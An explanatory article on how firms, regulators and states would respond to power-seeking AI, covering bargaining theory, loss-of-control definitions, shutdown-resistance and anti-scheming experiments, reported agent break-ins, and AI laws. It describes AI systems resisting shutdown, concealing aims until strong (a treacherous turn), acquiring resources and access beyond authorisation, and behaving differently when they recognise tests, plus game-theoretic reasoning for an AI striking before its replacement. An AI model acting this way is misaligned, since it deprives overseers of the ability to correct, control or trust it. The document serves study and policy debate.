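# How states, firms and regulators would respond to power-seeking AI systems

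## Power-seeking AI and the institutions that would respond

In writing about artificial intelligence, power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what a task and its operator allow, because these are useful for many different goals. The concern is mainly about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent with a payment card, passwords and an internet connection already has some of the means to get more money and access.

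If people saw an AI system gathering power in this way, it is uncertain who would act, how, or how soon. The firm that trained the model might act, as might the company that rents out the servers, a regulator, or a head of government. Each controls something different, and each would have to act on a belief about the system that could be wrong. Engineers can often tell from the logs what an agent did, but they have much more trouble establishing why it did it.

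### The argument that AI systems would seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in a form that later writers still cite. He defines power, roughly, as anything that is useful in a given setting to many kinds of agent, whatever their goals. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep such power in ways the designers did not intend, caused by a problem with the system's objectives. In one of his examples, an AI system that runs an electrical grid has faulty objectives, and during certain storms it sends electricity to town A and none to town B. People may die, but the system has not broken into other computers to improve its planning, and it does not resist the engineers who come to disconnect it. Carlsmith considers it misaligned but much less dangerous than a system that seeks power in these ways.

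Power is useful for many different goals because an agent that chooses among plans does better, other things equal, when it has more plans to choose from. Money, computing time and access to other systems all widen the choice, whatever the goal, and being switched off ends it. So an agent told to prove theorems and an agent told to sell shoes have some of the same reasons to keep running, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities, obtain better technology and collect resources. These five aims come from a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, and the general claim is called instrumental convergence. OpenAI observed a small version of it after training two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The players learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although the reward depended only on who saw whom.

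Carlsmith applies the claim only to fairly advanced systems. They must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or political strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what more power would let them do. Even for these systems, he treats the claim as an empirical prediction that could be wrong, since training might produce systems that never consider seeking power. Some object that many intelligent people don't seek power. He replies that their circumstances hold them back, since few people try to found a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection is that human ambition comes from evolution, which AI systems do not share. He answers that his argument depends on the usefulness of power, not on how a system originated, but grants that developers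 who train against power-seeking might succeed, since evolution did not select against it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, later raised it to above 10%, and called the estimate highly unstable.

### Loss of control

People fear that power-seeking AI could lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, uses this term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot.

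Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. According to the February assessment, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. That assessment predates the agent break-ins of the following summer.

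Other writers and officials use "loss of control" more loosely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, applies it to cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 is broader still, covering a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that would include many ordinary faults. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "significant loss of control events" when referring to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*, 2026).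 Under the February definition, the attack would count only if regaining control had been extremely costly or impossible.

If emergency powers depended on a loose definition, officials would face constant alarms and would probably learn to ignore them. The strict definition describes the disaster well but is a poor trigger for action, because it depends on how hard recovery proves to be, which nobody knows until they have tried. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the industry's published safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

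### Capability, conduct and motive

An institution may react to what a system can do, what it has done, or what people think its goals are, and these can differ.

A furniture retailer gives an agent a cloud account with ten rented servers and asks for a sales forecast by Monday morning. Late on Saturday, the agent rents forty more servers and charges them to the company's card. The agent's capability is clear, and was the same on Friday: it can place orders, pay for them and run programs on machines that nobody at the retailer is watching. Its conduct is also clear, because the invoice gives the time and the number of machines. But the retailer can't tell the agent's motive from the invoice. The agent may have calculated that ten servers would miss the deadline, or a careless instruction may have told it to finish at any cost. A faulty script may have repeated the same order four times. Or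 the agent may have been preparing somewhere to keep running after Monday.

Small changes to the story make the differences between the three clearer. If a manager had approved the expense by telephone, the same forty servers would involve no power-seeking. If the agent had no card but kept writing in its reasoning that it needed more machines, there would be grounds for suspicion but no charge on the invoice.

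*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among seven warning signs of loss of control, and the unapproved servers would fit it. The study borrows from intelligence work the distinction between an indicator, which is a behaviour that would signal trouble, and an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5 and mostly follow conduct. At level 1 the evidence comes only from laboratories, at level 2 isolated incidents have appeared in systems in use, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. But other signs on the list, such as scheming, involve motive, which an observer can only infer.

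Some critics would rather not describe AI systems in terms of motives. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that suits headlines but hinders understanding. Carlsmith thought that "options-seeking" might mislead less than "power-seeking". The complaint about vocabulary is fair, but responders still need some idea of what a system will do next. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, which stops once someone breaks the links between the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system adapts to whatever the responders try. A government that mistook an adversarial system for an accident might restore the system's connections too early, while one that mistook a faulty script for an adversarial system could keep services offline for days.

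Evidence about motive is also the easiest to corrupt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests and can produce different outputs when they do. Even developers may not know why a model acted as it did. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspected a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, but said it was uncertain.

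### Who controls what

Developers, the firms that train AI models, can change, pause or withdraw their models, usually without anyone else's permission. They do not have this control over copies outside their systems, because anyone with the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough computing power can run the model.

Cloud and network firms control compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which models run, and the connections between them. A cloud firm can suspend an account paid for with a stolen card without knowing the motives of the agent using it. Routine identity checks already provide some protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 models could not reliably pass the checks required to rent servers, a key step in copying themselves.

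Customers and victims control access to their own systems. The furniture retailer can cancel its card, and a company under attack can change its passwords. They may also have the first evidence that something is wrong, but it helps others only if they share it. In November 2026 a US government task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026).

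Regulators control whether an AI system can be sold. Where the law allows, they can demand information, attach conditions to the sale or take a product off the market. These powers don't stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's machines.

States have the most power because they control law and force. They can go to court, seize equipment, send police or soldiers, and put pressure on other states. But they are not necessarily the fastest to act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. They argue that if private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

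How soon anyone responds depends first on when they detect the problem. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face ended. A delay like this matters more when a capable system is trying to escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which such a system already operates independently but still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify. Once it has spread to other machines, a single firm may no longer be able to stop it.

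### From closer watching to armed force

The possible responses run roughly from mild to drastic:

1. The developer or the customer watches the agent more closely and reads its logs.
2. They narrow its permissions, for example by removing its payment card or its internet access.
3. The developer pauses the task, or pauses the model for everyone.
4. The developer retrains the model or withdraws it.
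5. Cloud firms suspend the accounts and servers that the system uses.
6. A regulator bars the product from the market.
7. Several firms or governments together deny the system compute.
8. Governments or network operators cut off part of a network, or all of it.
9. Authorities cut the power to data centres or to whole regions.
10. A state sabotages or attacks the computing facilities, possibly on another state's territory.

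The order is only approximate, since a ban on a product that millions use could cause more disruption than switching off one data centre. In general, though, responses further down the list shift the burden from the firm that made the decision to people who had nothing to do with the system, and they require more parties to agree. The parties could also do nothing, which is likely wherever each expects another to act.

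Most of these steps aim at containment, or stopping a system from acting or spreading further, even if copies remain. Gruetzemacher, who grades containment measures by severity, treats neutralisation as a separate task. A contained system may start again when the measures end, so someone has to find and disable what remains before it is safe to reconnect.

### Preemptive and preventive action

Scholars of war distinguish preemptive action, taken against a threat the actor believes is imminent, from preventive action, taken against a threat the actor expects to grow later, while it can still be defeated. The distinction applies fairly easily to AI.

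If the retailer's agent has copied its weights to servers in three countries, and engineers expect the copies to start running within the hour, a government that orders the servers shut off is acting preemptively. If no agent has done this, but tests suggest that next year's model could, a government that halts that model's training is acting preventively. In both cases, the government might use the same power to order a data centre to shut down.

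Preemption and prevention rest on different evidence. Preemption usually responds to something the system has already done, and the uncertainty is about what it will do next and how soon. Prevention relies on capability and on guesses about a motive that a future system may never have, so it runs a greater risk of a false alarm, meaning a response to a system that was not seeking power. The case for prevention is that the system is weaker now, and milder measures may no longer work by the time better evidence is available.

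### What evidence exists

No state has yet faced a catastrophic case of power-seeking AI, so the evidence on how institutions would respond is indirect. Theories of conflict explain when a party has reason to strike early at a rival that is growing stronger, though most were written about human rivals. Laws and emergency plans show who may give an order, but not whether anyone would give it or whether others would comply. Engineers can estimate what shutting down computing power or networks would achieve and what it would break.

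Exercises and surveys provide more direct evidence about these decisions. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers who face an invented crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two that contained elements of a loss-of-control incident, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises exposed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of such an incident. But players do not suffer the effects of a blackout they order, so they may decide differently in a real crisis.

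The incidents of 2026 show how institutions, mostly firms, made decisions under pressure in cases well short of catastrophe. The evidence on drastic action by states comes from older cases, in which governments responded to other perceived dangers such as nuclear programmes, malicious software and a foreign supplier of network equipment. Those cases show how governments behave when they fear something they do not fully understand, though none of the threats could plan its own escape, as a power-seeking AI might.

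## Theory: when to act early against a system that is gaining power

Political scientists have a well-developed account of why states attack rivals that are growing stronger, and a few philosophers and legal scholars have begun to apply it to AI systems. The account starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful, so anyone who recommends striking early has to explain why the two sides could not have made a deal.

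### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two parties who have $100 to divide and can keep any split they agree on. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each side ($50 minus $20), and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The argument assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling on total defeat, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute, if necessary with side payments. Under those conditions, conflicting goals are not enough to explain a war.

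Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties may fight anyway. One is private information. If each side is sure that it would win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength or conceal it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about their own army's recent reforms and about Russian weaknesses. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan of attack.

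The other reason is the commitment problem: a party that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it. This problem can arise even when each side knows the other's strength exactly. A rising state can offer its neighbour generous terms today, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to give way because it would now fare worse in a fight. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded.

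Preemptive action involves a different commitment problem from preventive action. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. He doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they worried about it only late in the crisis.

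In his formal model of preventive war, the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after one period and then stays there. The declining side's cost of fighting is c, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much both sides value the next period relative to the present one. The declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For parties that care a great deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a modest expected shift satisfies the inequality. The parties bear the losses from a war once, but its result determines the outcome in every later period.

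*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause preventive wars, preemptive wars and wars over assets that confer power. Powell also warns against assuming that better information brings peace. In the 1930s Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions to find out whether they would satisfy him. As it grew more certain of his aims, it became more willing to fight. Better tests of AI systems could make conflict with them more or less likely, depending on the results.

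### A worked example

Suppose that people and an AI system compete for resources over two periods, and that controlling the resources is worth 1 per period. If people fight now, they lose 0.1 from the fighting itself and have a 0.9 probability of winning, which would give them control in both periods. The expected value of fighting now is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7.

If people wait, they get the benefit of 1 in the first period and then have to bargain with a stronger system. Let p be their chance of winning a fight at that point, and suppose that fighting reduces the AI system's payoff by 0.1, win or lose. The system can expect 1 − p − 0.1 from a fight, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. People can therefore keep at most p + 0.1, and waiting is worth at most 1.1 + p.

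People keep that much only if they set the terms. If the system sets the terms, and people would also lose 0.1 from a later fight, they keep only p − 0.1.

| People's later chance of winning (p) | Cost of acting now | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if people set the later terms | Value of waiting if the AI system sets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
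| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

On the favourable terms, people act only in the first case. They wait if the loss of power is smaller (p = 0.7), and they also wait if acting would do them a lot of harm, even though they expect to become much weaker. On the unfavourable terms, they act in all three cases. Fearon's model uses the unfavourable terms, with the rising side making the demands. At p = 0.7, people should wait only if they expect to get more than half of what the two sides gain by not fighting.

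The first row also illustrates the commitment problem. A fight now is worth 1.7 to people and 0.1 to the AI system, which has a 0.1 chance of winning 2 but loses 0.1 either way. If the system could bind itself to take only 0.2 in the second period, people would get 1.8, and both sides would be better off than if they fought now. But by the second period the system can expect 0.6 from a fight and has no reason to settle for 0.2. People can foresee this, so they reject the offer.

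The decision could also change with the chance that acting now succeeds and the burden of guarding against the AI system. If people's chance of winning now were only 0.6, acting would be worth 1.1, and they would do better to wait even at p = 0.3. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if guarding against an enemy forever would use up more resources than trying to remove the threat. Similarly, if watching the AI system reduced people's payoff by 0.2 in each period, waiting in the second row would be worth at most 1.4, and people would act.

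### Would people and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to anticipate what others will do. He argues that war between such systems and humanity would be a serious risk because both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe.

Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree about who would win a war between them, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. No formula converts a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and no such war has ever been fought. He acknowledges that this difficulty alone doesn't produce disagreement, since two sides can be equally unsure. But he thinks that AI systems and people might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who regard AI systems as tools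 might also take their own victory for granted and never consider bargaining.

The commitment problem comes from growth in AI capabilities. Models improve as developers use more data and compute, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly help to build their successors. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because they can turn a strong position into a weak one before the next negotiation, whereas a gradual shift leaves time for a series of small bargains.

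Some bargains that would reassure people would also transfer power. If an AI system accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns feared Stalin might use the advantage to demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over off-switches or over an AI system's freedom to improve itself. This view may be too pessimistic, because Fearon's argument about territory works only if the parties can't trade it in small pieces. An operator can return an agent's internet access and payment card separately, and watch what it does with each.

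A war with AI systems might also be harder to limit. States have often relied on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which each side expects the other to respect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and making AI systems more similar to people. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. Limits on growth address the commitment problem most directly, because a party that isn't getting stronger has less need to make promises about its future strength.

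### Legal rights as a way out

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a change in the law as the remedy. An AI system is currently the property of the company that made it. The company has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ even partly from the company's own, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A strategic system would foresee this and have reason to resist.

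They model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack by people includes shutdown, retraining and total control. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently, since a half-measure would invite retaliation. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI system's listed first:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
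| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, a player gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If the other ignores, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored.

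Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment do not help, because a system that already expects to be destroyed has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew stronger, and the peace it produced would depend on fragile assumptions. In their example, a system with this right gets a payoff of 1,500 from obeying people who exploit it and 1,000 from attacking them. It therefore obeys, but it would attack if the payoff from obeying fell by more than 500.

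Instead they would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, much as corporations can. Political rights would probably be unnecessary. People might supply an AI system with computing time, for example, in return for a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, but courts could enforce billions of ordinary bargains. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and the gains would add up until continued trade had a higher expected value than victory. A system with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

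In Salib and Goldstein's account, the prospect of losing trade deters an attack, so deterrence doesn't depend on retaliation. This answers the objection that repeated dealings cannot restrain a party able to eliminate the other. Fearon makes that point about his gunslingers, since a dead man can't retaliate in the next round.

Trade gives AI systems a reason to avoid conflict only while people can sell them something worth more than what the systems could seize by winning. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep selling their labour even if AI systems became better at every task, because the systems' time would be too valuable to spend on lesser work. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, shows that trade would still produce some gain, but not that the gain would exceed the value of the land, energy and chips that people control.

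A more serious difficulty is that if people give the system computing time in return for its work, every contract makes it stronger. Powell lists concessions that strengthen the recipient as a cause of war. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems might use their rights to gain power, but expect the incentives for peace to outweigh this. That would be easier to accept if what the system received were small compared with what it already had, but early on it might be most of what the system had.

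The conclusion also depends on the choice of game. Salib and Goldstein say that other games are possible, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. But that game has only two moves, so pausing a task and destroying a system count as the same act. Most responses available to a developer or a cloud firm fall between those two, and they may provoke much less resistance than destroying the system would.

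### Does an AI system fit a model built for states?

The bargaining model treats each side as a single actor with steady aims. Salib and Goldstein consider this plausible for AI, since millions of copies with identical goals could act as one if they could coordinate. Goldstein adds that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight, as rebels in civil wars often have none. People are harder to treat as a single actor. The company that shuts down a troublesome system gets most of the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. Competing companies may also disagree about whether there is a threat.

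The bargaining model also assumes that the party bargaining today is the one that will be stronger tomorrow. This is usually true of states, but AI capabilities often grow when a developer replaces one system with another, and the new system's goals may differ from the old one's. If they do, the old system gains nothing from the new one's strength. Like a declining state, it has a reason to act before its replacement arrives, even if it is unlikely to succeed. On this view, announcing that a system will be retrained next month could be more dangerous than the growth of its abilities.

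In other respects, people dealing with an AI system have advantages that states lack against their rivals. People supply the compute that the system needs to grow, so they may be able to stop the shift in power without a fight. A developer can also copy a model and test it thousands of times, which no government can do with a foreign leader. Competition makes it harder to withhold compute, because a developer that stops training may fall behind one that doesn't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states, which might attack each other to avoid falling behind.

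It is also unclear how much an AI system would lose in a fight. Fearon's model measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, so even heavy damage counts as a small loss to a party that cares intensely about winning. An AI system might care about finishing its task and not at all about losing most of its copies, which would leave less room for a deal. At the other extreme, many present-day agents may have no lasting goals, in which case the ideas of bargaining and promising don't apply to them. Engineers would still need to contain any that do damage, but could treat them as faulty machinery.

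The theory is therefore most useful for identifying which factors matter, such as the speed of growth, the downsides of acting and whether a promise can be enforced. It can't provide numbers for them, and it usually assumes that people know they face a system that is seeking power.

### How often would an alarm be right?

In practice they would have to infer this from imperfect evidence. Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in some group are seeking power, that a test detects 90% of these, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of 10,000 systems, the test would flag 90 of the 100 that are seeking power and 495 of the 9,900 that are not. So 90 of the 585 flagged systems, or about 15%, would be seeking power.

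Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless systems are so much more common. If engineers reduced the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 15% to about 48%. If they kept the 5% rate but added a second test with the same accuracy, about 77% of alarms would be correct for systems that failed both, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. The second test would add much less if both reacted to the same odd phrase in a system's reasoning.

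Acting on an alarm is better than doing nothing if the probability that the alarm is right, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the harm that acting would cause. A 15% probability is therefore enough if the loss prevented is more than about 6.7 times the harm caused. Pausing one agent for an afternoon would easily meet that condition if the agent might otherwise steal customers' passwords. Cutting off a country's internet would meet it only if the alternative were catastrophic. Even then, if a pause would prevent most of the same loss, the extra loss prevented by cutting off the internet must justify the extra harm.

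False alarms also weaken the case for striking early. In the worked example, the people deciding whether to act know that the system is hostile and growing. If only 15% of such beliefs were correct, striking at every alarm would hit more than five harmless systems for each dangerous one. States have acted on false alarms about human enemies, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. With AI systems, a reversible measure that causes little disruption and allows time for another test is often better than either striking or ignoring the alarm.

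### Systems that expect to be stopped

The calculation treats detection rates as fixed, like those of a medical test, but a strategic system might change its behaviour because of the test. In the worked example, a system that reveals its aims now faces a fight worth 0.1 to it. If it conceals them until the second period, when people's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3, it can expect a payoff of at least 0.6.

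Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A hostile AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved. It turns against them once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. Its earlier good behaviour is poor evidence of its aims, since a friendly system would behave the same way.

The argument assumes a lot about the system, which must have goals that extend beyond its current task, understand how people would react, and conceal its aims throughout training without a revealing mistake. Less capable systems would presumably try this first and fail, which would give developers some warning. But if developers simply trained away each failure they noticed, they might be left with the systems that failed less visibly.

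An AI system might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) criticises earlier writers for neglecting this possibility and concentrating on systems that pursue their assigned objectives in harmful ways. Gruetzemacher uses the same kind of reasoning to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that credible containment measures and resilient infrastructure would deter a system considering a takeover by making it less sure of success.

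Both effects could be real. Strong defences make an open attack less attractive, but they encourage honesty only if an honest system fares better than one caught hiding something. If developers replace every system that admits to an unwanted goal, a system gains nothing by admitting to one. A policy that responds to small infringements with small restrictions, and keeps drastic measures for serious misconduct, gives a system less reason to hide.

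### Experiments on shutdown and testing

Experiments have begun to show how far current models behave in these ways. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models resist being switched off. They gave models a series of simple mathematics problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

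In an early round of the study, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. A later version covered more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, and in one set-up the rate reached 97%. Small changes in wording made a large difference. Models resisted more often when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake, and they obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

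Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation. The models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Clearer instructions also reduced resistance in Palisade's later trials, but did not eliminate it in every model. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

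The results are weak evidence for a treacherous turn. The models interfered openly, in a test, to finish arithmetic problems, whereas a system waiting for a better opportunity would have let the computer shut down. The experiments do show that a model can obstruct its operators without any long-term plan, which is still a problem for an operator who needs to stop it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied concealment more directly with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. After training, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of artificial situations fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

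However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited this reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, and more common when they removed the suspicion. They therefore could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised tests. The researchers also designed the situations to tempt the models, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model's choice. A model that behaves better in a test isn't necessarily hiding a plan, since training may have taught it to be careful in such situations.

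For someone deciding whether to act, the reason matters less than the effect on the test's accuracy. Suppose that systems recognising the test reduced detection in the earlier example from 90% to 30%. An alarm would then be right about 6% of the time instead of 15%, and the test would miss 70 of the 100 power-seeking systems instead of 10.

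## Law and emergency plans: who may order an AI system stopped

As of December 2026, few officials have the legal authority to act if they suspect that an AI system is gathering power. Most AI laws in force require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but the European Commission can also take a model off the EU market. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department stretched export-control law to make one company withdraw two models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create an explicit shutdown power, but Congress has not passed it.

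| Law or bill | What triggers it | Who decides | What they can order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk found in an evaluation | European Commission | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Usually slow, but urgent interim measures are possible |
| US export-control law (in force) | A national security concern about an export | Commerce Department | A licence requirement for foreign users | At once, by private letter |
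| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | One of four kinds of incident | Department of Homeland Security | Suspension or shutdown | At once, but the company has 15 days to report the incident |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | Nobody | Nothing; the developer must report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force, not specific to AI) | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Ministers | Almost any proportionate measure | At once, with a vote in Parliament soon after |
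| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force, not specific to AI) | A major public security incident | State Council | Limits on communications in a particular area | No fixed period |

### The European Union

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

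Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are close to orders, because a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about the EU as a whole. Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out the evaluation, and an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists may prompt one. Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore act because of what a model can do, before the model has harmed anyone.

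The Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can demand the model weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. They can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps prevent the provider from learning the Commission's tests and training its model to pass them.

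All this takes time, because the AI Office has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation and must give the provider a period in which to grant access. If the Commission then wants to impose a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. The July regulation provides a shorter procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

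The shorter route, the Commission's interim power, requires both a danger and an apparent breach of the Act. A provider that had followed every specific rule could argue that there was no breach, but the Commission could reply that the provider had failed in the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risks. A provider might also argue that the Commission lacked the authority to create the interim power, because it adopted the regulation under two provisions about how it conducts evaluations and fining proceedings. No court has settled this question.

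A bigger gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released, so a power-seeking system may first appear before the Commission's powers begin. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights out, within five days.

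### American states and the executive order of June 2026

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) observes that loss of control has begun to appear in legislation. One example is California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let any official order a model stopped.

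New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The states could lose control of the subject if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. The sponsor's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the federal bill would bring the states' frontier safety laws under national rules.

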